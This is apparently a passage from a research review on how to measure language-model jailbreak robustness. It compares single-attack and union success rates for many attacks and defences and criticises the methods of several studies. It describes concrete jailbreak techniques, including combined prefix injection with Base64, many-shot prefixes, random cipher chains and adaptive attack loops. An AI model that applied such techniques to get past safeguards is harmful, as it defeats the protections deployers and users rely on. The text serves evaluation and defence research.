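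*MIXAT* tests the version of R2D2 built on Zephyr 7B, an open chat model with weak safeguards, on 40 HarmBench behaviours. GCG, the only attack used in R2D2's training, succeeds on none of them. PAIR and AutoDAN succeed on three each, TAP on six, human-written jailbreaks on 18, and PAP, the persuasion attack, on 26. At least one attack succeeds on 31 of the 40, a union rate of 77.5%.

The limits alone would have told a reader little here. PAP's ASR puts the union at 65% or more, and the ASRs add up to 140%, so the upper limit is 100%. If the attacks were independent, the union would be

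1 − (1 × 0.925 × 0.925 × 0.85 × 0.55 × 0.35) = 86%

or about 34 behaviours. The actual figure of 31 suggests that the attacks overlap but still add to one another. A partial count in the same paper shows where the additions come from. PAP, TAP, PAIR and the plain requests together break 28 behaviours, only two more than PAP alone. The remaining attacks bring the total to 31, so human-written jailbreaks, which broke 18 behaviours by themselves, contributed at most three new ones to that total.

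Without R2D2, GCG broke 34 of the 40 behaviours on this model, and the union of the attacks broke all 40. R2D2 therefore protects 34 behaviours when judged by GCG alone, but only nine when judged by the union. It also refuses about two-thirds of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so the low score against GCG came with a considerable loss of usefulness.

PAP-AT trains the same Zephyr model as R2D2, but teaches it to refuse persuasive rewordings of harmful requests. PAP then breaks only one behaviour out of 40, while GCG breaks 22. At least one of the attacks tried breaks 31, the same number as for R2D2. The two defences are therefore equally poor by the union rate, although R2D2 would look far better in a test with GCG alone and PAP-AT would look far better in a test with PAP alone.

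The table gives *MIXAT*'s results for these and four other cases. CAT is the adversarial training on perturbed embeddings, and LAT is a similar method that perturbs the vectors in the model's inner layers instead. RPO is the tuned protective prompt. The last column is calculated from the six attack columns, and every other figure is a percentage of the same 40 behaviours.

| Defence and model | GCG | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Union | Union if independent |
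|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, Zephyr 7B | 0.0 | 65.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 86 |
| PAP-AT, Zephyr 7B | 55.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 85 |
| CAT, Qwen2.5 14B | 5.0 | 30.0 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 93 |
| CAT, Llama 3 8B | 7.5 | 30.0 | 47.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 90 |
| RPO, Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
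| LAT, Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 58 |

On Llama 3, CAT cut GCG's successes from 19 behaviours to three, but the number of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 36 to 33. PAIR succeeded on 28 behaviours against the defended model and 27 against the original, a difference too small to be meaningful. The pattern is the same on Qwen2.5 14B, where CAT cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 5% and that of human-written jailbreaks from 100% to 2.5%. PAIR's rate fell only from 82.5% to 72.5%, and the share of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded fell from 100% to 92.5%.

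RPO did worse, leaving the model more vulnerable to this set of attacks than it was without the defence. Its prompt cut TAP's ASR from 47.5% to 15% and AutoDAN's from 22.5% to 5%, so a test with either attack alone would have shown a clear improvement. But the ASR of human-written jailbreaks rose from 82.5% to 100%, GCG's rose from 47.5% to 60%, and the union rose from 90% to 100%.

LAT has the lowest union of the six, at 40%, and no single attack broke more than a quarter of the behaviours. That figure belongs to the model that LAT's developers released. When *MIXAT*'s researchers retrained it with the public code, they got a union of 67.5% and couldn't reproduce the better result. (Their own method, which trains on two kinds of attack at once, reaches 25% on the same Llama model.)

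Most of the difference between the GCG and union columns comes from switching to a better attack, and a smaller part comes from combining attacks. For R2D2, switching from GCG to PAP adds 26 behaviours, and the remaining attacks add five. Where the best attack did not already succeed on every behaviour, the union exceeded it by 12.5 to 20 points, far more than the maximum of 2.2 points that Croce and Hein found for image classifiers. For language models, even a tester who knew the best attack in advance would miss many vulnerable behaviours by running it alone.

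### How steady these figures are

Forty behaviours is a small test, and several of the attacks involve chance because they sample text from a language model. To check how much this matters, *MIXAT* generated five of the attacks three times against the same CAT-trained Zephyr model. PAIR's ASR was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%, and the union ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%. A single union rate can therefore be off by a wide margin, at least for a defence of middling strength. For the undefended model, the union rate was 100% every time.

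These swings also mean that one run gives only a lower bound on how many behaviours the same attacks could break. A behaviour that PAIR broke in the first run is vulnerable to PAIR, even if PAIR failed on it in the third run. Pooling the three runs would give a union of at least 70%, and probably more.

A larger check on 240 HarmBench behaviours supports the main pattern. The researchers repeated the less compute-intensive attacks, leaving out GCG because it would have needed six days of computing per model. On the CAT-trained Zephyr, the best attacks, PAP and TAP, each succeeded on 38.3% of behaviours, and at least one attack succeeded on 56.2%. If the attacks had succeeded independently of one another, that figure would have been about 70%. The shortfall is more than 30 behaviours, which is much firmer evidence of overlap than the three behaviours in the R2D2 example.

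The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of attacks. Against R2D2, PAIR succeeded on three of 40 HarmBench behaviours but on 35 of 40 harmful prompts from XSTest. PAP, by far the strongest attack on HarmBench, was weaker than PAIR and TAP on the XSTest prompts. The share of requests that got through with at least one of PAP, TAP, PAIR or the plain request was 70% on HarmBench and 95% on XSTest. So PAIR's 7.5% in the table doesn't show that R2D2 learned to resist PAIR in general.

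### One attack, many settings

Attacks have settings, and a paper usually reports one choice of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ask how much this leaves out. Their *union coverage* is the union success rate with the variants of one attack in place of different attacks. They add a *variant sensitivity measure*:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

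It is zero if every variant does equally well, and close to one if a single variant works and the rest fail.

PAIR comes with three sets of instructions for the model that writes the attack prompts, based on role-play, logical appeal and the endorsement of an authority. In a test on 100 HarmBench behaviours, the three sets succeeded against Mistral 7B on 53%, 55% and 69% of the behaviours after three rounds of refinement. At least one set succeeded on 88%. Against Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model, the best set succeeded on 75% and at least one set succeeded on 93%.

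The three versions' successes overlapped little. After one round on Mistral, their ASRs were 19%, 17% and 24%. If the successes were independent, at least one version would have succeeded on 49% of behaviours, and the measured figure was 48%. Knowing that one version had failed on a behaviour was therefore almost no help in predicting whether another would fail too. Maple and colleagues take this as a sign that different instructions reach different behaviours, but they didn't compare it with three runs of the same instructions, so extra attempts may explain part of the higher combined rate.

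Their other case is bijection learning, an encoding attack that teaches the model a made-up code through examples in the prompt and then sends the request in that code. They created 36 variants by varying how many letters the code changes and how many examples the prompt contains. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best variant broke 17% of the behaviours, and all 36 together broke 43%. Testing only the best variant would therefore have missed more than half of the vulnerable behaviours.

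The detailed results make that 43% a little less impressive. As the paper defines its settings, the best variants on Llama use a code that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the model received the request in ordinary English after some examples. The six variants of this kind differ only in the number of examples, and together they succeeded on 31% of requests. Adding the variants that changed eight letters brought the total to 43%, and those that changed 13 or more never worked. Much of the increase therefore came from sending the same plain text with different numbers of examples.

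| Attack and model (Maple and colleagues) | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Union | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

The variant sensitivity measure is harder to interpret than the union because it depends on how many poor variants the tester includes. Adding a useless variant raises the measure but doesn't change the union. For PAIR on Mistral, the measure is 0.43 over all nine combinations of instructions and rounds, but only 0.14 for the three-round versions alone, which any serious attacker would use. For bijection learning on Llama, it drops from 0.84 to 0.52 without the 24 variants that never succeeded.

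### Newer models

The choice of attack hardly matters for models with little protection, because almost any attack works on them. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested 30 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and each had a success rate of at least 50%. Success rates varied far more between attacks in its results for two OpenAI models from 2025.

GPT-5.1 had an average attack success rate of 29.5%. Six attacks, including TAP, never succeeded, while one that makes the model handle two interleaved tasks reached 94%. Some attacks also worked often on GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, even though its average was only 9.1% and half of the attacks never succeeded. Mousetrap, which hides the request behind several steps of decoding, succeeded on 82% of the requests, and an attack that presents the request as work on a crime report succeeded on 51%.

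*Jailbreak Foundry* gives no union rates, but the rate must be at least 82% for GPT-OSS-120B, nine times the average across attacks, and at least 94% for GPT-5.1. The average is a poor summary for a defender because it falls whenever a tester adds an attack that doesn't work, even though an attacker would use the one that does.

A tester who tried one of the 30 attacks at random on GPT-OSS-120B would have an even chance of scoring zero. Picking ten at random would still miss both Mousetrap and the crime-report attack 44% of the time. Reusing the attack that worked best on another model would not help either, since the interleaving attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 scored zero on GPT-OSS-120B. Requests disguised as code, equations or structured documents succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B.

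Luo and Han found similar contrasts when they gave attacks of the same type equal numbers of tries. They compared four attacks that disguise the request by embedding it in a structured text, writing it as a code-completion task, reversing the text or translating it into other languages. Each attack had up to 36 queries for each of 100 behaviours. On Claude Sonnet 4, the four attacks succeeded on 60%, 24%, 0% and 0% of behaviours, so at least one attack succeeded on between 60% and 84%. On GPT-4o, they succeeded on 98%, 97%, 80% and 0%. A tester who used only translation would have given both models a perfect score, even though the same attack succeeded on 100% of behaviours with Vicuna and 71% with Llama 2.

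These figures are for models with only their own refusal training, so the problem isn't limited to experimental defences with narrow training.

### Defences whose union stays low

A low union is much better evidence for a defence than a low ASR, and a few defences do have a low union. The best source is *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a survey in which Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences against nine attacks. They used the first 50 requests of AdvBench, an older collection of harmful instructions, and ran Llama 3.1 8B as an *agent*, a system in which a language model makes plans, calls tools and keeps a memory.

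They publish each attack's success rate (ASR) but not the share of requests that get through under at least one attack, so the table below applies the two limits to their figures. The ICD defence adds examples of refusals to the prompt. SafeProbing checks for the model's own signals that the content is unsafe while the model generates a response. Paraphrase rewords the user's message before it reaches the model, and Prompt Guard is a classifier that screens incoming messages.

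| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Highest single ASR | Union lies between | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% and 100% | 8.0% |
| ICD | 66% | 66% and 100% | 7.2% |
| RPO | 64% | 64% and 90% | 57.2% |
| SafeProbing | 18% | 18% and 46% | 6.4% |
| Paraphrase | 2% | 2% and 6% | 33.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100.0% |

ICD and RPO show the same pattern as the earlier defences. ICD scored 0% under GCG and 66% under AutoDAN, but the 0% is not evidence that ICD works, because GCG also scored 0% on the undefended model. *MIXAT* reports 57.5% for GCG on the same undefended model, with different requests and no agent around it, so Mia and colleagues may have run a weak version of the attack. The comparison is fairer for RPO, which cut an attack that hides requests in code from 62% to zero and a cipher attack from 40% to zero, but cut AutoDAN only from 76% to 64%.

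No attack got a request past Prompt Guard because it blocked everything, including all 250 harmless XSTest prompts. Robust Aligned also refused every harmless prompt, yet one attack still succeeded against it 24% of the time.

Paraphrase looks more promising. Its ASR was 2% against each of the three attacks, so at most 6% of requests would get through if all three were tried. However, it made the agent refuse a third of the harmless prompts, and it raised the ASR on XSTest's openly harmful prompts from 2.5% with no defence to 6.5%. On a second model, Qwen3.5 4B, the ASR rose from 3.7% to 10.4%. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that a paraphrase defence raised the ASR on Mistral 7B, though the paper ran each prompt only once. Rewording probably destroys the careful phrasing that some attacks need, but occasionally makes a plain request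 sound more innocent.

At most 46% of requests get past SafeProbing when all nine attacks are tried, compared with at least 76% without a defence. If the attacks' successes overlap as much as those in *MIXAT*'s tests, the true figure for SafeProbing is probably nearer 30% or 40%. No single ASR could have established this improvement. SafeProbing also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the undefended agent did. However, nearly one request in five still got through under TAP alone, and none of the nine attacks targets SafeProbing specifically.

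Even when no request gets through under any of the attacks tried, that result covers only the output the judge examines. Mia and colleagues ran three further attacks aimed at agents, using requests from a benchmark called AgentHarm. Self-Eval, a defence in which the model checks itself, had a final ASR of 0% under all three. But in the steps before the final reply, one of these attacks had made 93.6% of the agent's plans unsafe, compared with 26% for an agent with neither attack nor defence. Another had left unsafe content in 95.7% of the memory they examined, where later tasks could pick it up. Among the nine ordinary attacks, AutoDAN got past the same defence on 44% of requests.

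## What happens when several techniques are merged into one attack?

A union rate covers only attacks that a tester runs one at a time. People who jailbreak models by hand tend to mix techniques in the same conversation. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) labels the techniques in a collection of jailbreak conversations, and most conversations have more than one label. Role-play appears in these mixtures more often than any other technique.

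Testing two techniques separately doesn't show what they would do together. Suppose an encoding gets a model to produce behaviours 1 and 2, and role-play gets it to produce 2 and 3. A prompt that combines them might elicit behaviour 4, which neither elicited alone, but it might also fail on behaviour 1 because the role-play triggers a refusal. The merged attack can therefore succeed on more or fewer behaviours than the two techniques cover between them when used separately.

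Success rates alone sometimes show which has happened. The union of the parts can't exceed the sum of their ASRs, so if

ASR of the merged attack > ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₖ

then the merged attack broke at least one behaviour that none of its parts broke. If its ASR is lower than that of its best part, it failed on some behaviour that this part broke. Between those limits, a reader needs the results for each behaviour.

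### The first experiment

Wei and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2023. They collected 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's records of people trying to make its models misbehave. They sent each request in up to 30 forms to GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the right topic, or unclear. Only harmful answers counted as successes, regardless of quality.

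Three of the attacks combined several techniques. The smallest used prefix injection, a ban on the usual words of refusal, and Base64 encoding. A larger one added rules about writing style, and the largest also asked for the kind of content found on a website and set further formatting rules.

| Attack (Wei and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
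| Ban on refusal words | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Those three merged | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| With style rules added | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| With website content and formatting added | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On GPT-4, none of the simple techniques had a success rate above 44%. Every attack that reached 50% combined two or more techniques. One of these was AIM, which uses both role-play and control over how the reply begins.

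However, GPT-4's results don't prove that merging techniques works on prompts where each technique fails alone. The smallest combination merged three techniques whose separate attack success rates add up to 81%, well above the merged attack's 56%. If their successes were independent, at least one of the three would have worked on about 61% of prompts, so an attacker who tried them in turn might have done just as well.

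Claude's results are much better evidence. Used separately, the same three techniques succeeded on none, five and 12 of the 32 requests, so at most 17 requests were vulnerable to any single technique. The merged attack succeeded on 21, including at least four that had withstood each technique on its own. A likely reason is that the merged attack exploits both mismatched generalisation (through the encoding) and competing objectives (through the other two techniques).

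Wei and colleagues also tested the compositions on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks, in case the compositions happened to suit the original 32. The largest composition still succeeded on 93% of the 317 with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

The 100% in the bottom row comes from a union of 28 static attacks, although Wei and colleagues call it an "adaptive attack" because a real attacker could pick whichever one works on a given request.

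Claude v1.3 resisted role-play almost completely. Three of the four popular role-play prompts never got it to comply, and the fourth worked on three requests (the paper's text reports zero for all four prompts, but its results table shows the three). Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when two of these prompts were used to ask it. Attacks that combined other techniques, without any role-play, still got Claude to comply with up to 84% of the requests.

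Simple attacks, by contrast, worked easily on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the compositions hardly ever did, and nearly all its replies to them were unclear rather than refusals. It also failed the harmless question in the same format. The model couldn't follow Base64, so it couldn't understand any attack that contained it, however good the other parts were. A similar limitation may explain why Chu and colleagues' Combination attack did slightly worse on Vicuna than Base64 alone.

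A low ASR for a complex composition can mean that the model is too weak to understand the attack. A tester can check by sending harmless questions in the same disguise, as Wei and colleagues did. If the model fails them too, the test is worth repeating on a more capable model.

### Are longer combinations stronger?

The Wei experiment suggests that more techniques make a stronger attack. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale in *h4rm3l*. They wrote a small programming language in which an attack is a chain of techniques. A language model then writes 20 new chains at a time, imitating examples from a pool. The system tries each chain on five harmful requests, and chains that score above the pool's average join it as examples for later rounds.

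Across 10,460 attacks from this search, average attack success rate generally rose with the number of blocks. Doumbouya and colleagues take this as support for the idea that combining blocks makes attacks more successful.

The search itself may explain much of the trend. Each round imitates what worked before, so later attacks may have better-chosen blocks and better wording as well as being longer. Isolating the effect of length would require removing blocks from successful chains one at a time, or comparing random chains of different lengths. The judge was also imperfect. It agreed with the human consensus on 78% of replies, and 28% of the replies it labelled harmful were not.

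On a test of 50 requests, the search's best attack on each model beat the best existing attack by between 10 points (GPT-3.5) and 50 points (GPT-4o). Composition does not explain the whole gain, because the search tuned its attacks to the target while the existing attacks were fixed. The tuned attacks often worked poorly on other models. For example, the ten best against Llama 3 70B did not carry over to Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from the same series.

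Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, took 20 reversible ways of transforming text, such as ciphers, reversed words and Morse code, and combined them into random chains. Using one chain per request had a low attack success rate. With 25 different chains per request, at least one succeeded on 84% to 91% of 320 HarmBench behaviours, depending on which of five Claude and GPT-4o models was attacked.

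Those figures are about the same as for the 20 transformations tried separately, counting a success by any of them. Huang concludes that a random chain is, on average, about as effective as a single transformation. Chaining therefore made each attempt little more effective, but it greatly increased the number of possible attempts. Twenty transformations yield thousands of chains of two or three, far more than a developer could cover one by one in refusal training.

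A large supply matters because weak attacks add up quickly. If each chain succeeded independently on 8% of requests, 25 chains would break

1 − 0.92²⁵ = 88%

of them. As with any union, part of the measured rate may be the judge's false alarms. Huang also calls this an adaptive attack, but the chains are random and take no account of the model's earlier replies.

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of techniques more systematically in *Compositional Jailbreaking*. They applied all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple rewriting techniques to 520 harmful requests and sent the results to versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek. Most pairs did no better than the stronger technique alone, and many did worse. In a few pairs the techniques reinforced each other, but which pairs did so depended on the model.

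Some pairs fail before the prompt reaches the model. When the second technique rewrites the output of the first, it can erase the first one's effect, as a paraphrase might do to carefully worded role-play. The tester is then using a single technique but calling it a composition. Bugnot and colleagues therefore checked whether both changes survived in the final prompt before asking whether the pair was any stronger.

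How the techniques were chosen explains much of the difference between these results and the impressive combinations of 2023. Wei and colleagues chose techniques that they expected to complement each other, but most pairs have no particular reason to work well together. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares combinations chosen by experts with those from a random search, both drawn from the same pool of techniques. The experts' combinations had a higher average ASR on every model. The random ones often included techniques that added nothing or lowered the success rate.

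Expert skill didn't seem to uncover new kinds of weakness, at least on Grok and Gemini, the two most vulnerable models. Random and expert combinations of techniques succeeded in much the same subject areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairings of model and area. A random search may therefore be enough to find where a model is weak, but it will underestimate how weak the model is.

### Adding a prefix to thousands of attempts

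Merging techniques can also save an attacker effort. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple attack that randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and adds small typing errors to a request. The attack sends new variations until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% when Claude was asked once in plain English.

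The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, which had looked very strong in its developers' tests. People reviewed the replies the judge had flagged, to exclude false alarms.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rises with the number of attempts N roughly according to

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the ASR at 10,000 to within 4.4 points on average for text. The individual prompts were unreliable. When the researchers sent successful prompts to the same model again, these worked only about 30% of the time on average, so much of the attack's power comes from the randomness of the model's replies.

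They then put a fixed prefix before every scrambled request. For Claude, the prefix was a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, a technique called many-shot jailbreaking. For the other models, they used a version of PAIR to find a prefix that worked across several requests.

| Model | ASR after 6,000 attempts | ASR with a prefix | Attempts with a prefix to match the first column |
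|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 |

The prefix raised the final ASR by 11 to 36 percentage points. The paper's text gives relative increases of 12%, 20% and 27% for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini Pro, which correspond to 10.7, 15.0 and 11.9 percentage points. The prefix also cut the number of attempts needed to reach the original ASR by a factor of 17 to 85. The saving in computation is smaller for Claude, because every attempt includes a hundred example exchanges.

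On Claude, the prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. Adding that to the other technique's 74.2% gives 80.5%, well below the 89.2% that the two reached together. By the rule above, some requests succeeded only when the techniques were combined. This is less conclusive than it looks, because the 6.3% appears to come from a single attempt per request, and the prefix might have done much better if it had also been given 6,000 attempts. Even so, a tester who tried the prefix only once would have dismissed a technique that made another attack nearly 30 times as efficient.

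### A compound attack on gpt-oss-20b

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, argue that safety training can withstand attack techniques used separately and still fail when they are combined. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B. Their attack combined a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a request that the model rate its own confidence in a structured format. They report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% for an individual method to 71.4% for the full combination.

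| Elements used (Shida and colleagues) | Categories of harm broken | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Contrast and persona | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Persona and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Contrast and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The percentages make the evidence look more precise than it is. The test used 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm, but the results count categories, and Shida and colleagues don't explain how many of the ten prompts had to succeed before a category counted as broken. The headline result is a rise from one broken category to five. If the categories were independent trials and the two attacks were equally good, Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small samples) puts the chance of a difference at least this large at about 10%.

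The results also don't show that the model resists each element separately, because only the contrast element was tested alone. Self-rating could account for most of the attack's success, since every combination that includes it broke at least three categories and the one pair without it broke two. Adding the persona to the other two elements made no difference, though a test with seven categories could easily miss a modest effect.

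Shida and colleagues propose that their results come from "cognitive overload", in which the model has so many tasks to handle that it neglects its safety rules. They did not measure overload or vary it independently of the techniques. The output format could explain the results equally well. The self-rating element asks for structured output, and Wei and colleagues had already found that an unusual output format could get past GPT-4's refusals on about a third of requests. To separate the explanations, researchers could give the model increasingly difficult harmless tasks alongside the request and see whether it refuses less often.

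The study makes a reasonable case for testing combinations of techniques on this model. It gives only a rough idea of how much combining them helps, and hardly any evidence of why.

### When merging backfires

Adding a technique to an attack does little when the attack already works. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, 2026) starts with an attack that presents a harmful request as a gap in a dataset for the model to fill in. In English, the attack succeeded on 80% to 100% of requests with two Gemini models, compared with at most 7% when the requests were made plainly. Safety training is weaker outside English, so Addagada expected the attack to improve if the model also had to answer in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic.

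Adding a request to answer in another language to the structural attack lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in 11 of 12 conditions. The largest drop was from 100% to 33%, for requests about financial crime with answers in Arabic. The structural attack already got past most refusals, so the language change could add little, and it made the answers vaguer and less useful. In some conditions the model answered in English despite the instruction, and the unusual request seems to have made it refuse more often. This was a small pilot, with 30 requests per condition and no test of the language change alone, but a judge from a different company confirmed the pattern.

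A poor answer counts as a failed attack only if the judge looks at its content. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in languages with little text online on three open models. The average attack success rate was 96.0% when a program looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language-model judge applied a detailed rubric. Heavy encoding can produce the same gap, because the model may not refuse but still garble the answer. A judge that only looks for refusals would therefore overrate attacks that combine many ciphers and translations.

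The damage may be smaller on the best models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which involve ciphers and some of which stack several techniques. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced people attacking real safeguards, who have good reason to keep the answers usable.

Techniques can also interfere with each other. In *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies*, Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues (2025) added GCG's optimised tokens to two attacks written in ordinary language, PAIR and WordGame. WordGame hides the incriminating words in a guessing game. They tested the attacks on the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and the ASRs below are from the judge they consider more reliable.

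| Model without an added defence | PAIR | PAIR with GCG | WordGame | WordGame with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 75.8% | 87.4% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.4% | 24.2% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3 | 58.4% | 91.6% | 82.0% | 80.4% |

Adding GCG made PAIR much more effective on Llama 3 but less effective on Llama 2. A different judge recorded an improvement on Llama 2, from 9.4% to 24.0%, so it is unclear whether GCG helped or hurt there. Adding GCG barely improved WordGame on any model. Ahmed and colleagues suggest this was because GCG pushed the model to open with a phrase of agreement, while WordGame led it to begin by talking through the puzzle.

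The large gain on Llama 3 may not be due entirely to merging the techniques, because the PAIR column uses prompts that other researchers had generated earlier, while the hybrid ran a new search against each model with up to 50 attempts per request. The table also has no column for GCG alone, so readers can't tell whether the hybrid beat GCG as well.

Ahmed and colleagues then switched on two detectors. JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal vectors, and Gradient Cuff measures how sharply small changes to the prompt alter the model's tendency to refuse. On Vicuna, the detectors stopped PAIR and WordGame almost completely when each attack was used alone. PAIR with GCG got 37% of requests past JBShield and 58% past Gradient Cuff. WordGame with GCG got 57% past Gradient Cuff. Adding GCG to WordGame had made no real difference without a detector, so tests on undefended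 models alone would have missed the hybrid's advantage.

JBShield blocked every WordGame hybrid on Vicuna, and on Llama 2 and Llama 3 both detectors blocked every attack, merged or not. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it describes both hybrids as reliably getting through these defences.

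## What does an attacker who adapts to the defence add?

Testing a defence against every published attack, and every combination of them, doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker who has studied it. Developers could have trained against those attacks or blocked them, because they all existed before the test. *AI Security Leaderboard*, which uses only static attacks, rewrote most of the public prompts it collected, expecting AI companies to have patched the exact wording of well-known ones.

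Attacks also tend to work best on the model they first beat, so a list of old attacks is largely a record of what worked on other models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed 62 attacks that had each beaten one of three leading models, unchanged, against all three. The replays worked 67% of the time on the model the attack had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time on the other two.

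### The loop that adaptive attacks share

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score them by sending them to the defended model and rating how close each came to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method for writing prompts, using what the scores revealed, and start again.

GCG, PAIR and TAP all follow this pattern. An attacker can adapt the loop by keeping the defence switched on, and can also include the defence's signals in the score or tell whoever writes the prompts how the defence works.

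The success of an adaptive attack depends heavily on how each attempt is scored. If the score records only success or failure, the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and the search is little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 in one of their attacks. Scores can also be misleading. In one test, which aimed to make a model print a certain phrase, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence, so the team checked all its attacks by hand.

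### Three early results from 2024

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) designed an attack for each model rather than for each request. They usually began with a prompt template that told the model how to answer. Where the system revealed token probabilities, they added a suffix, changed a few of its tokens at random, and kept any change that made a compliant opening more likely. A run could take up to 10,000 such steps.

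R2D2 had learned to refuse requests with GCG suffixes, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found it very sensitive to prompts containing an example of compliance to imitate. They switched to such a template and succeeded on all 50 of their test requests. The best earlier result they cite for R2D2 is 61%, on different requests. Token probabilities weren't available for Claude models, so the team used prefill attacks on most of them. They report a 100% success rate for every model in their main comparison, although their judge gave several false alarms on Claude 2.1. The techniques were all simple, and most of the adaptation consisted of finding which one worked on which model.

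Circuit breakers had a tougher initial evaluation than most defences. Zou and colleagues tested them against prefilling and two white-box attacks. One of the white-box attacks, the embedding attack, searches over embeddings instead of words. It succeeded on 15.7% of requests with a Mistral model and 9.6% with a Llama 3 model.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought these figures were suspiciously low for an attack with no limit on its changes. They used a search method that was less sensitive to its step size and started it from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, which raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then collected 20 replies per request during the search and counted a success if any of them was harmful. These extra chances added 42.8 and 48.3 percentage points, bringing both rates to 100%.

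This result is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could do. The embedding attack needs access to the model's parameters, and Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong as a test of models that companies keep private. The attack also had a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers. The result is mainly useful for showing that the original white-box test was too weak.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used experienced human testers instead. For each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, up to three testers, working independently, had 30 minutes each to get a harmful answer through an ordinary chat window. Human reviewers and a language-model judge then had to agree that the answer was harmful.

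The table compares their results with those of six automated attacks. All the defences use Llama 3 8B. DeRTa is a method from Yuan and colleagues that trains a model to refuse at any point in its answer, and Cygnet is a closed system that uses circuit breaking.

| Attack success rate (Li and colleagues) | Circuit breakers | LAT | DeRTa | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% (developers' figure) |
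| At least one of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | not tested |
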